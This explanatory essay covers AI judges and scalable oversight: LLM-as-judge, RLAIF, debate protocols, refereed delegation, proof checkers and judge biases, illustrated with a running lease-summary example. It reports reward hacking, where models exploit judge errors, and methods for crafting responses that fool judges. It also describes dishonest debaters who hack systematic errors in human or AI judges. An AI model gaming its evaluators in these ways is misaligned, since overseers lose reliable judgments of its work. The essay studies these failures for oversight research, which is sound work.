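# Can an AI Judge Settle Disputes Without Understanding What the Dispute Is For?

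## What would it mean for a judge to understand what a dispute is for?

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads one or more answers, arguments or claims and returns a verdict or a score. Much of its appeal is its low cost. According to Lambert's textbook on training such models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), having a person compare two answers costs about a dollar or more, while having a leading AI model do it costs less than a cent.

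People give each of these judges its task for a reason. For example, a developer wants a chatbot that gives better advice, or a builder wants payment for finished work. A judge can often reach a verdict without understanding that reason, by following a procedure or applying a rule as worded. The limits of this approach matter in debate, in training other models, and in adjudicating claims.

### Where AI judges work

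In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who is usually weaker than they are. Researchers developed the method for scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes as the problem of supervising AI that surpasses its human supervisors. They hope each debater will expose the weak points in the other's case, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone. To test whether the opposition helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Debate formats vary between studies. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a proposer offer a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then ruled the solution correct or incorrect.

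AI judges also score the work of models in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A reward model is one that supplies these scores. In the original method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces those people with an AI judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, expresses this change as a single substitution, replacing the probability that a human prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ given the prompt x with the probability that an AI model does. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while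 AI comparisons have little noise but more bias, so the AI's mistakes tend to lean in the same direction.

The best-known version is Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that introduced the term RLAIF. The judge uses a principle from a written list to pick the better of two answers. The feedback comes from a machine, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that it still rests on a constitution that people wrote.

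Training a model against a judge encourages reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Lambert gives the example of long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. In a stranger example, a model repeats rare word fragments because they happen to raise the reward model's score.

Adjudication is the newest use of AI in dispute resolution. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes argued only on documents (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The parties check the system's summary of their submissions, and a human arbitrator revises the outcome if necessary and issues the award. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's briefing *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system applies past decisions and a standardized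 rulebook to the facts of each new case.

### What goes into a verdict

For all their differences, these judges have the same general form. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write it as a function:

J(x, c) = y

Here x is the item under judgment, c is the criterion, and y is the verdict, which comes from a fixed, ordered set such as "incorrect" and "correct", or the numbers one to five. Real judges take in somewhat more, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller version in which the judge may see one item, a pair or a whole list, with or without a reference answer, and may return an explanation and suggestions along with its verdict. From here on, c stands for everything the judge reads besides the items: the instructions, the criteria, the reference answer if there is one, and any background supplied.

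The purpose of the task may or may not appear in c. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. Under this prompt, the judge must be impartial and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions. It should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and must not favour an answer for its length, its position or the assistant's name. The prompt contains nothing about who will use the verdict, or why those six qualities matter for the question at hand.

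A rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply, partly fills that gap. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a rubric as a way to turn implicit intent into explicit criteria. One of Lambert's example rubrics accompanies a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten criteria are tagged "Hard Rule" and the other five "Principle". Most of the hard rules need little more than counting or ticking off, such as the requirement for exactly five artifacts. But one requires the answer to convey a sense of intrigue that suits the exhibit, and nobody can check that without some idea of how the exhibit should affect its visitors.

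To find out how good a judge is, an experimenter needs to compare its verdicts with ground truth, the correct answers known independently of the judge. Elasky and colleagues had ground truth for both of their tasks because they could check programs against test cases and logic puzzle solutions against a hidden grid. *CompassVerifier* (2025) distinguishes this kind of objective judgment, which compares a response with a known answer, from subjective judgment, which has no known answer and assesses qualities like usefulness and creativity. A contested construction claim is closer to the subjective kind, because the arbitrator has documents and rules but no known answer to check a decision against.

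### A lease and two summaries

Suppose someone asks for a summary of a lease, in under 200 words, to help a tenant decide whether to sign. A judge has to choose between two summaries. Summary A has 195 words and omits the penalty for leaving early. Summary B has 210 words and includes it. They are otherwise equally accurate and clear.

Procedural judging means deciding by a fixed procedure or by the wording of a rule, without asking what either is for. A procedural judge counts the words in each summary. Summary A wins because it is under the limit and summary B is eleven words longer than allowed. Anyone can check the verdict by recounting.

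Purpose-aware judging means deciding partly by what the task or rule is for. Such a judge starts with the tenant, who has to decide whether to sign. If the rent is $1,500 a month and the penalty is two months' rent, a tenant who might have to move for work stands to lose $3,000 over a clause that summary A leaves out. The limit is probably there to keep the summary short enough to read, and a few extra words hardly threaten that, so the judge picks B.

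The definition includes the word "partly" because a purpose-aware judge cannot disregard the limit. A 900-word summary would probably lose however complete it was, because a tenant might give up halfway. The judge also has to guess why the limit exists, since the instruction does not explain it. Perhaps the summary has to fit a box on a screen that cuts off everything after 200 words. In that case, if the penalty comes at the end of summary B, the tenant will never see it, and a judge who chose B will have broken the rule without any benefit.

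The boundary between text (the wording of a rule or instruction) and purpose (the aim behind it) is also not perfectly sharp. The words "for a tenant deciding whether to sign" are part of the text, and a procedural judge can read them as just a description of the reader. A purpose-aware judge infers from them an unwritten requirement that the summary include whatever would change the tenant's mind.

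Somebody could write that requirement into the rubric. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of how language models build rubrics for legal work, starts from the observation that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. If the rubric includes the line "mentions every charge the tenant might face", a procedural judge will catch the omission in summary A. It will then fail both summaries, A for the missing penalty and B for its length, and it will need another rule about which failure is worse to choose between them. Whoever writes the rubric must therefore do some of the thinking about purpose for the judge, in advance and for every lease.

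Two more summaries complete the picture. Summary C has 190 words and includes the penalty, and summary D has 240 words and omits it.

| | Serves the purpose | Fails the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfies the text** | Summary C: both kinds of judge accept it | Summary A: **hard case** |
| **Breaks the text** | Summary B: **hard case** | Summary D: both kinds of judge reject it |

A case is hard when text and purpose support different verdicts, or when the text gives no answer. Summaries A and B are hard for the first reason. For an example of the second, suppose a summary has 198 words if "month-to-month" counts as one word and exactly 200 if it counts as three. The instruction does not settle how to count, so a procedural judge needs an extra rule for counting, and a purpose-aware judge will probably ask whether the difference could matter to the tenant.

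Reward hacking can put an answer in the same cell as summary A. If the reward depends only on word count, training gives a model no reason to keep the penalty in the summary and some reason to drop it when space is short. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a way to search for such answers. For each criterion in a rubric, an attacking model writes a response designed to score well on the criterion while violating its intent. The judge scores the response, and a separate step checks whether it violates the intent. The response counts as having fooled the judge only if it scores high and the violation is confirmed.

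### Four things that understanding can mean

Understanding a dispute could mean being able to solve the problem, being able to check a solution, knowing what the criteria are for, or caring about that aim. A judge can understand a dispute in some of these senses but not others.

Solving the lease task would mean writing a good summary from the lease itself. Experimenters measure this ability by giving the judge the problem without a proposed answer, as Elasky and colleagues did with each of their judges. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% by itself. In the experiment, it judged solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%.

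Checking an answer takes less skill than finding it, at least on some tasks. People who could never solve a Sudoku can still confirm that a completed one has no repeated digit in any row, column or box. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested language models as both solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku. Better solvers tended to be more accurate checkers, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or from a model in the same family. To measure what a checker contributes, the researchers subtract the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the checker has added 15 percentage points.

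A judge can apply criteria well without knowing what they are for. A word-counting program can check the length of a summary perfectly with no information about tenants. A lawyer who writes excellent summaries and checks other people's carefully might still misjudge A and B if she doesn't know that the reader hasn't signed yet. The penalty matters less to a tenant who signed last week and wants a reminder of when the rent is due.

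This knowledge is also different from a habit of departing from the wording, and is sometimes a reason to follow the wording closely. Chehbouni and colleagues report evidence that language models often substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt and conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Suppose a judge were asked to grade the lease summaries for fluency alone. If it marked summary A down for its missing penalty, it would ignore the criterion's wording and defeat its purpose, because people grade fluency separately in order to see it apart from content.

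Caring about the aim means letting it determine the verdict. A clerk may know that the tenant needs to hear about the penalty and still choose summary A because the clerk's supervisor checks only word counts. Using the term this way for an AI judge leaves open whether the model feels anything. It is hard to tell from outside whether a judge cares about the aim or only knows it, because its explanation might mention the tenant's interests when something else produced the verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed on such explanations had not tested whether they were faithful to the model's reasoning.

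Whether a judge can settle a dispute without understanding its point depends mainly on whether it needs to know what the criteria are for. Much of the experimental evidence is about solving and checking, largely because researchers can score those abilities against ground truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for instance, accounts for what judges believed before the debate to separate what they already knew from what the debate added. This carefully isolates the effect of debate on accuracy, but it does not address whether the judge knows why anyone wanted the answer.

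Chen and colleagues come closer by editing scientific claims and checking whether the verdict changed only when it should. In a comparison of judges at similar levels of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that did not affect the right answer, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that did. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still miss most of the changes it should detect. However, the researchers varied only the item x, kept the criterion c fixed, and set aside whether a judge understands the criterion.

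A test of that understanding would instead keep summaries A and B the same and change the reader. The reader would be an office whose form holds at most 200 words, rather than a tenant deciding whether to sign. A judge that knows what the limit is for should switch from B to A. Summaries C and D wouldn't help, because a procedural judge and a purpose-aware judge agree about both.

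## When is following a procedure enough?

In some settings, a judge can reach the right verdict every time by following a procedure without knowing what it is for. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which require different things of the judge.

Perfect procedural justice combines an independent standard for the right result with a procedure that is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is a cake that several people should share equally. One person cuts the cake and takes the last slice, so the cutter has a strong incentive to make the slices equal. A referee only has to make sure that the cutter chooses last, and doesn't need to measure the slices or know that equality is the aim. But whoever chose the rule did need to know the aim, because the same rule would reliably produce the wrong division if the hungriest person ought to get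 the most.

Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only people who committed the crime, yet a court can follow every rule of evidence and still convict an innocent person. A judge who knows what the trial is for may notice such an error. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) applies this sort of standard to AI judges in court, asking how anyone could show that they are more accurate than human judges.

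Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever each of them ends up with is fair because they actually played by fair rules, so the judge only needs to know whether they did.

Procedural judging works best when the procedure is close to perfect. Computer scientists have designed several such procedures that let a weak judge settle disputes about work far beyond its abilities.

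### Refereeing a long computation

Suppose a client pays two contractors, Ana and Ben, to run the same program on the same input, and they report different results. The program takes 2³⁰ steps, or about 1.07 billion. At one step per second, the client would need about 34 years to repeat the whole computation.

The way out is called refereed delegation. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Feige and colleagues, beginning in 1988, on a weak verifier who faces two or more stronger parties and can assume that one of them is honest. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) sets out a later two-party version by Canetti and colleagues, which works by binary search:

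1. Ana and Ben agree on the state of the machine, meaning everything in its memory, before the first step. They disagree about the state after step 2³⁰.
2. The referee asks each of them for a hash of the state at the halfway point. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Finding two different states with the same hash is practically impossible, so the referee can compare the hashes instead of the memories.
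3. If the hashes differ, Ana and Ben had already parted ways by the halfway point, and the referee keeps the first half. If the hashes match, the referee keeps the second half.
4. The referee does the same with the remaining half, and so on. After 30 rounds one step is left, and Ana and Ben agree on the state before it but not on the state after it.
5. The referee runs that step and rules against whoever got it wrong.

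If Ana is honest, she cannot lose. She reports only true states, so any state they both accept is true. The last step therefore starts from a true state, and running it produces the state Ana reported. Ben can choose where to depart from the program, but he must do it somewhere between the shared start and his false result, and the search will find a place where he did.

The referee only has to work out for itself what one instruction does to one known state, such as what two numbers add up to. It doesn't need the whole memory, because a contractor can supply the few entries that the instruction uses, with a short proof that they belong to the agreed state. The procedure is the same whether the program forecasts the weather or calculates a payroll. But the computation must be deterministic, because two honest contractors could disagree about a step that involves chance.

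Blockchains use this method to catch false results. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, and repeating every long computation on all of them would take a lot of computing power. Some systems instead let one participant post a result and let others challenge it. *Dave* (2024) describes a challenge procedure that sorts competing claims into small groups and matches them against one another. Each match narrows the disagreement to a single step of the computation, and checking that step eliminates one of the two claims. A participant can also lose a match by running out of time. This time limit stops a cheat from stalling forever, but it could presumably also defeat an honest participant whose connection failed. In that case, the rule and its purpose would support different verdicts.

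*Verde* (2025) extends the method to the training of AI models. When two trainers report different results, the referee finds the first training step at which they diverged, then the first operation within that step where they differ, which might be part of a matrix multiplication. The referee checks only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing and communication needed to rerun the full step, where it could have to handle many gigabytes of data. The client learns which trainer ran the program as ordered. But if the client ordered the wrong program, both trainers may run it correctly, and the referee will have no dispute to settle.

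### Proof checkers

A proof checker doesn't need an opponent, because a formal proof contains every step. Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program at its core then checks each inference against fixed logical rules, without using the ideas behind the proof.

This makes Lean an excellent judge of mathematics that few people can follow. "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month and included a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain optimization problems. Aaronson's earlier "Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance" describes a Google DeepMind system that settled nine problems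 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote all of its proofs in Lean. People can accept that each formal statement follows from the axioms without trusting the AI or understanding its strategy.

Somebody has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, because the natural numbers include no negatives. Lean therefore accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. A person who had ordinary subtraction in mind would have a valid proof of something they consider false.

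The same gap can appear on a larger scale. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that complex numbers can label its points in a consistent way. The question had been open since 1947. Alpöge wrote the paper, which is nearly 100 pages long, with Anthropic's model Claude. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid said this was making mathematicians confident that the statement is correct, but that the work of connecting the written proof to the formal one had just begun. People who know what a complex structure is supposed to be still have to do that work.

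### Why a weak judge might referee a strong debate

Most questions are not stated as a program or a formal proof. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a procedure for questions in general. In a zero-sum debate, two AI systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements, until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and his colleagues stress that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

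They compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, because that depends on a vast tree of possible replies. But if two very strong players finish the game from there, the novice can count the score. That single game is evidence about the whole tree, because each player had every reason to choose the best moves available. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) similarly describes debate as a process that eventually zooms in on a claim that is easy to verify.

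Irving and colleagues illustrate the zooming in with an example about counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob says which half she has miscounted.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
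| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

At each stage the judge confirms that Alice's two numbers add up to her previous one. At the end the judge has to answer only one question alone, whether 15 is prime. 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Each extra round doubles the range a debate can cover, so 100 rounds could cover 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which no computer could check one at a time.

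The general result uses complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as with Sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can check the numbers one by one, storing only its place and the total so far. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves is also in PSPACE.

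Suppose H is a judge that works in polynomial time, and q is the question. If Alice makes one statement x and the judge checks it, she can win when there is some x that H accepts, which corresponds to NP. Once Bob can reply with y, she needs an x that H still accepts whatever y he chooses. Further turns extend the pattern:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Irving and colleagues observe that with a polynomial number of turns, formulas of this form cover all of PSPACE. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge under which perfectly played debate gives the right answer. The judge still does only a short check, and the extra power comes from the opponents taking turns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that letting debaters cross-examine each other about earlier statements extends the result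 to a larger class, NEXP.

In a real debate, the judge would be a person with limited attention. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest total number of bits from the input and the debate transcript that a judge must inspect to be sure of deciding correctly.

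In their main construction, the question takes the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and then three bits of Alice's transcript, namely the value at that gate and its two inputs:

bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

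For a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, the judge reads 33 bits out of more than a billion. An AND gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, so if Bob points to one where Alice has written inputs of 1 and 0 and an output of 1, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits to settle any question that depends on all n bits of its input.

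So the judge must decide on its own whether one gate follows its rule. It knows which kind of gate belongs there because everyone in this model knows the circuit in advance. Since the circuit defines the correct answer, Bob can accuse Alice of miscalculating the circuit's output, but he cannot object that the circuit is wrong for the client's problem.

### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

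The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest debater might lose because the honest strategy takes too long to compute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarize it, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest debater gains no advantage from using exponentially more.

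The underlying computation can include questions for a person. A review of medical research, for example, might require hundreds of decisions about whether a study was well designed. Having experts make them all is expensive, so the debaters predict what the experts would decide and argue only where their predictions differ. The judge may then have to answer only one question, such as whether a particular study was well designed. That is much less work than writing the review, but unlike checking an AND gate, it takes some idea of what good design is for.

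Even with efficient debaters, a procedure can fail because neither of them knows where an argument goes wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose N is a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. Alice claims that N has no factor in a certain range of 300-digit numbers, and she is wrong. As in the prime-counting debate, she splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor, and Bob has to challenge one of them. He would need to know the factor to pick the half that contains it each time. If he guesses, then after about a thousand rounds he will almost certainly arrive at a number that doesn't divide N, and Alice will win even though the judge does the division correctly.

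Every step of that debate was easy to check, and the judge made no mistake. The judge also learns nothing from Bob's failure, because the debate would have gone much the same way if Alice had been right. Alice could win without knowing where her argument failed, as long as she broke it into pieces in such a way that Bob couldn't find the bad one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, now the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the factoring example, Bob might believe that the range contains a factor and that each half is equally likely to contain it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she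 can't reliably say which estimate to correct, and she no longer benefits from not knowing.

The guarantee assumes that the overall answer is stable, meaning that it doesn't hinge on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Suppose an argument has a million steps that must all be true. The conclusion is certain if every step is certain, but if each step is 99.9999% likely and the errors are independent, the chance that they all hold is only 37%. A true claim may therefore fail to win if its only support is an argument this fragile. At the bottom of a prover-estimator debate, the judge still has to settle some small subclaim directly.

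### When the judge's mistakes are predictable

So far the judge has always answered the last question correctly. To see what happens when it answers wrongly, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She hides her error at 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. Bob plays perfectly and brings the debate down to 91, but the judge thinks 91 is prime and rules for Alice. Asking again would help if the judge's mistakes were random, but a systematic mistake will recur each time the question comes up.

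The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats such errors as a central weakness of human supervision. Its *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among their sources. Another piece from the institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, formalizes the problem by assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a known distribution. If ε is one in a thousand, the judge would do very well on random questions, but debaters do not choose their questions at random. If the full argument contains a million possible last questions, the judge may be wrong about a thousand of them, and a dishonest debater has to reach only one. Training could also lead debaters to questions that people rarely meet, where the judge might be wrong far more often.

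Voudouris and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding argument for recursive debate, where debaters keep breaking claims into smaller ones. They argue that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and call exploiting such errors judge hacking. There is some evidence that human judges are vulnerable. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges sided with the debater who used a bias-exploiting argument in 121 of 196 responses, or 62%.

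Voudouris and colleagues propose a diverse jury as the remedy. If three jurors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three make the same mistake, such as thinking 91 is prime, they will agree on the wrong answer.

AI jurors tend to have this second problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly their errors correlate, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means the jurors all err on the same items. Juries drawn from a single Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark, and mixing model families did not restore independence. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, however,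 deliberation raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member AI panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels without that diversity did not improve. The diverse panels mixed both models and assigned personas, so it isn't clear which helped.

The AISI post suggests a different defence, called Bob rejection. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, and Alice, who is arguing that a claim is true, wins only if her case survives these changes. Bob can now correct the judge about 91. But he can also change the answer for 89 to "not prime", which would defeat an honest Alice whose count of 25 depends on that one answer. She needs an argument with enough independent support to survive the loss of any small set of answers. A commenter on the post doubted that hard questions would always have such an argument, because Bob might be able to overwrite every relevant answer. Another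 asked how anyone could measure ε without ground truth. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison.

### Trying the procedures on the lease

These results suggest that a procedure can replace most of a judge's skill at checking, but the standard of correctness has to come from outside the procedure. The two lease summaries are a useful test. Summary A omits the penalty for leaving early, while Summary B includes it but runs ten words over the limit.

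Debate works well for deciding which summary follows the instruction as written, because the debater defending summary A can point to the word limit and the judge only has to count the words.

Now suppose the question is which summary is better for the tenant. B's defender shows the judge the penalty clause, and A's defender points out that B is too long. The judge can check that both facts are true, but must still decide whether A's missing penalty matters more than B's ten extra words. The debaters can't narrow this disagreement by dividing it, as they could with a miscounted range of numbers. They can bring in more facts, such as a screen that cuts off everything after 200 words, but the judge can't decide how much each fact matters without knowing what the summary is for.

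Irving and colleagues' everyday example of a debate has the same feature. Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution. But Irving and colleagues assume the judge can rank any two destinations, so the preferences that make one vacation better than another are already settled. In their sample instructions, they tell the judge to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing", and what is useful depends on what the traveller wants.

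The judge also needs some skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Irving and Askell's argument that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of capability. A judge who cannot see that the expedited service answers the passport objection will gain little from hearing both sides. Access to the facts matters too. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

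Pure procedural justice needs no outside standard for the result, but someone must first decide that the choice doesn't matter. If two summaries are equally good, the judge can toss a coin and accept either one. Tossing a coin between A and B, however, would leave the tenant without a warning about the penalty half the time.

A stronger objection is that the debaters could argue about the purpose of the limit. A's defender might claim that the limit exists because of the screen, and B's defender that it only keeps the summary readable. Suppose B's defender then produces an email in which the tenant asks what it would cost to leave early and says that a few extra words are fine. The judge can read the email and choose B without working out why tenants care about penalties. The standard still comes from outside the procedure, but from the tenant's words rather than the judge's understanding.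 Without such an email, the judge has to decide which account of the limit is more plausible, and that takes some knowledge of why people ask for short summaries of leases.

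## What do AI judges get wrong, and is missing purpose the cause?

Suppose an AI judge reads the lease and picks summary A, which leaves out the penalty for leaving early. It may have misread the penalty clause and missed the omission. It may favour whichever summary it sees first. It may have answered an easier question, such as which summary reads more smoothly. Or it may have noticed the omission but still decided based on the word limit, because it didn't understand what the tenant needs.

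A judge that puts the word limit first has failed to understand the purpose. Even a judge that knew why tenants read summaries could make the other mistakes. All of these mistakes lead to the same verdict, so counting wrong verdicts can't show which one the judge made.

### Judges that cannot tell which answer is right

Mathematics is a good place to look for errors caused by lack of skill rather than missing purpose, because the instructions ask for the correct answer, which is also what everyone wants. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models as judges of paired worked solutions to maths problems. The judge had to decide whether both solutions, only one or neither was correct. The best judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, classified 90% of pairs correctly on grade-school problems but only 61% on competition problems. The leading judges were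 right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and had most trouble when both were wrong.

When only one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the correct solution came from the solver with the better overall record, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker solver.

A judge could produce this pattern without checking any mathematics. Suppose one solver is right on 80% of problems and another on 50%, and their errors are independent. In 100 problems, the stronger solver alone will be right about 40 times and the weaker solver alone about 10 times. A judge that always backs the stronger solver will get about 40 of those 50 disputes right, or 80%, and will get every dispute wrong in which only the weaker solver is right.

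That shortcut works for a developer who wants to know which of two models is better, because Stephan and colleagues found that judges reliably identified the better one. But it doesn't help a student who needs the answer to a particular problem. For that, the researchers found it better to have the judge solve the problem itself and take a majority vote among its answer and the two models' answers.

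Judges can also fail by accepting most of what they review. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a National University of Singapore experiment, published as *Beyond Consensus* (2025). Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs, and each model then checked the feedback from all fourteen. The judges recognized more than 96% of the good feedback but caught less than 25% of the bad.

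Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 900 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are good, a judge that recognizes 96% of the good pieces and 25% of the bad ones will classify 864 good pieces and 25 bad ones correctly, for an accuracy of 88.9%. A judge that accepted everything would score 90%.

Such a judge might be poor at telling good feedback from bad, or it might just set too low a bar for acceptance. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating these two faults, measures the ability to tell them apart as:

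d′ = z(share of good feedback accepted) − z(share of bad feedback accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and a d′ of zero means no ability to tell good feedback from bad. A judge that recognizes 96% of good feedback and catches 25% of bad has a d′ of about 1.08. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad feedback, 53.5%, but recognized only 83.8% of the good, which gives a d′ of about 1.07. The comparison is rough, because 96% and 25% are limits rather than exact scores, but it suggests that Gemini was stricter than the other judges without being much better at distinguishing good feedback from bad.

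The purpose of the feedback should determine how strict the judge is. A wrong explanation might waste an hour of a beginner's time, while a teacher can replace a rejected one in minutes, so a judge that considered the purpose would probably reject more. Missing purpose could therefore explain some of the leniency. It can't explain the low d′, because being stricter doesn't make a judge better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

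AICET made the panel stricter by rejecting any feedback that at least four of the fourteen judges rejected. This reduced the largest error in estimating a model's quality from 17.6% to 2.8%, whereas a majority vote reduced it only to 14.8%.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better judge. AICET found that a model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons with other models, did not predict how well the model caught bad feedback. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which excels at producing answers, missed almost half of the bad feedback.

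### Position, length and style

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists it alongside self-enhancement bias, a preference for answers the judge itself generated. Experimenters can detect position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test called Sage around this check in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 19,500 verdicts per judge. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all came from one model, so they were closer in quality. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts didn't match.

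| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The students' figures are not directly comparable with the AI figures, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different students. The students' figures therefore measure how often people disagree with one another, while the AI figures measure how often the same judge gives inconsistent verdicts. Some of the AI inconsistency is also random variation rather than position bias. If two answers are almost equally good, it may not matter much which one wins.

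Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair. For example, a judge might focus on length when comparing summaries A and B, but on completeness when comparing B and D. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair. Inconsistency fell by 16.1%, so shifting criteria seem to explain part of the problem, but most of it remained.

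Writing the rubric may have made the judge consider what the person asking the question wanted, but it may also have helped simply by keeping the criteria fixed.

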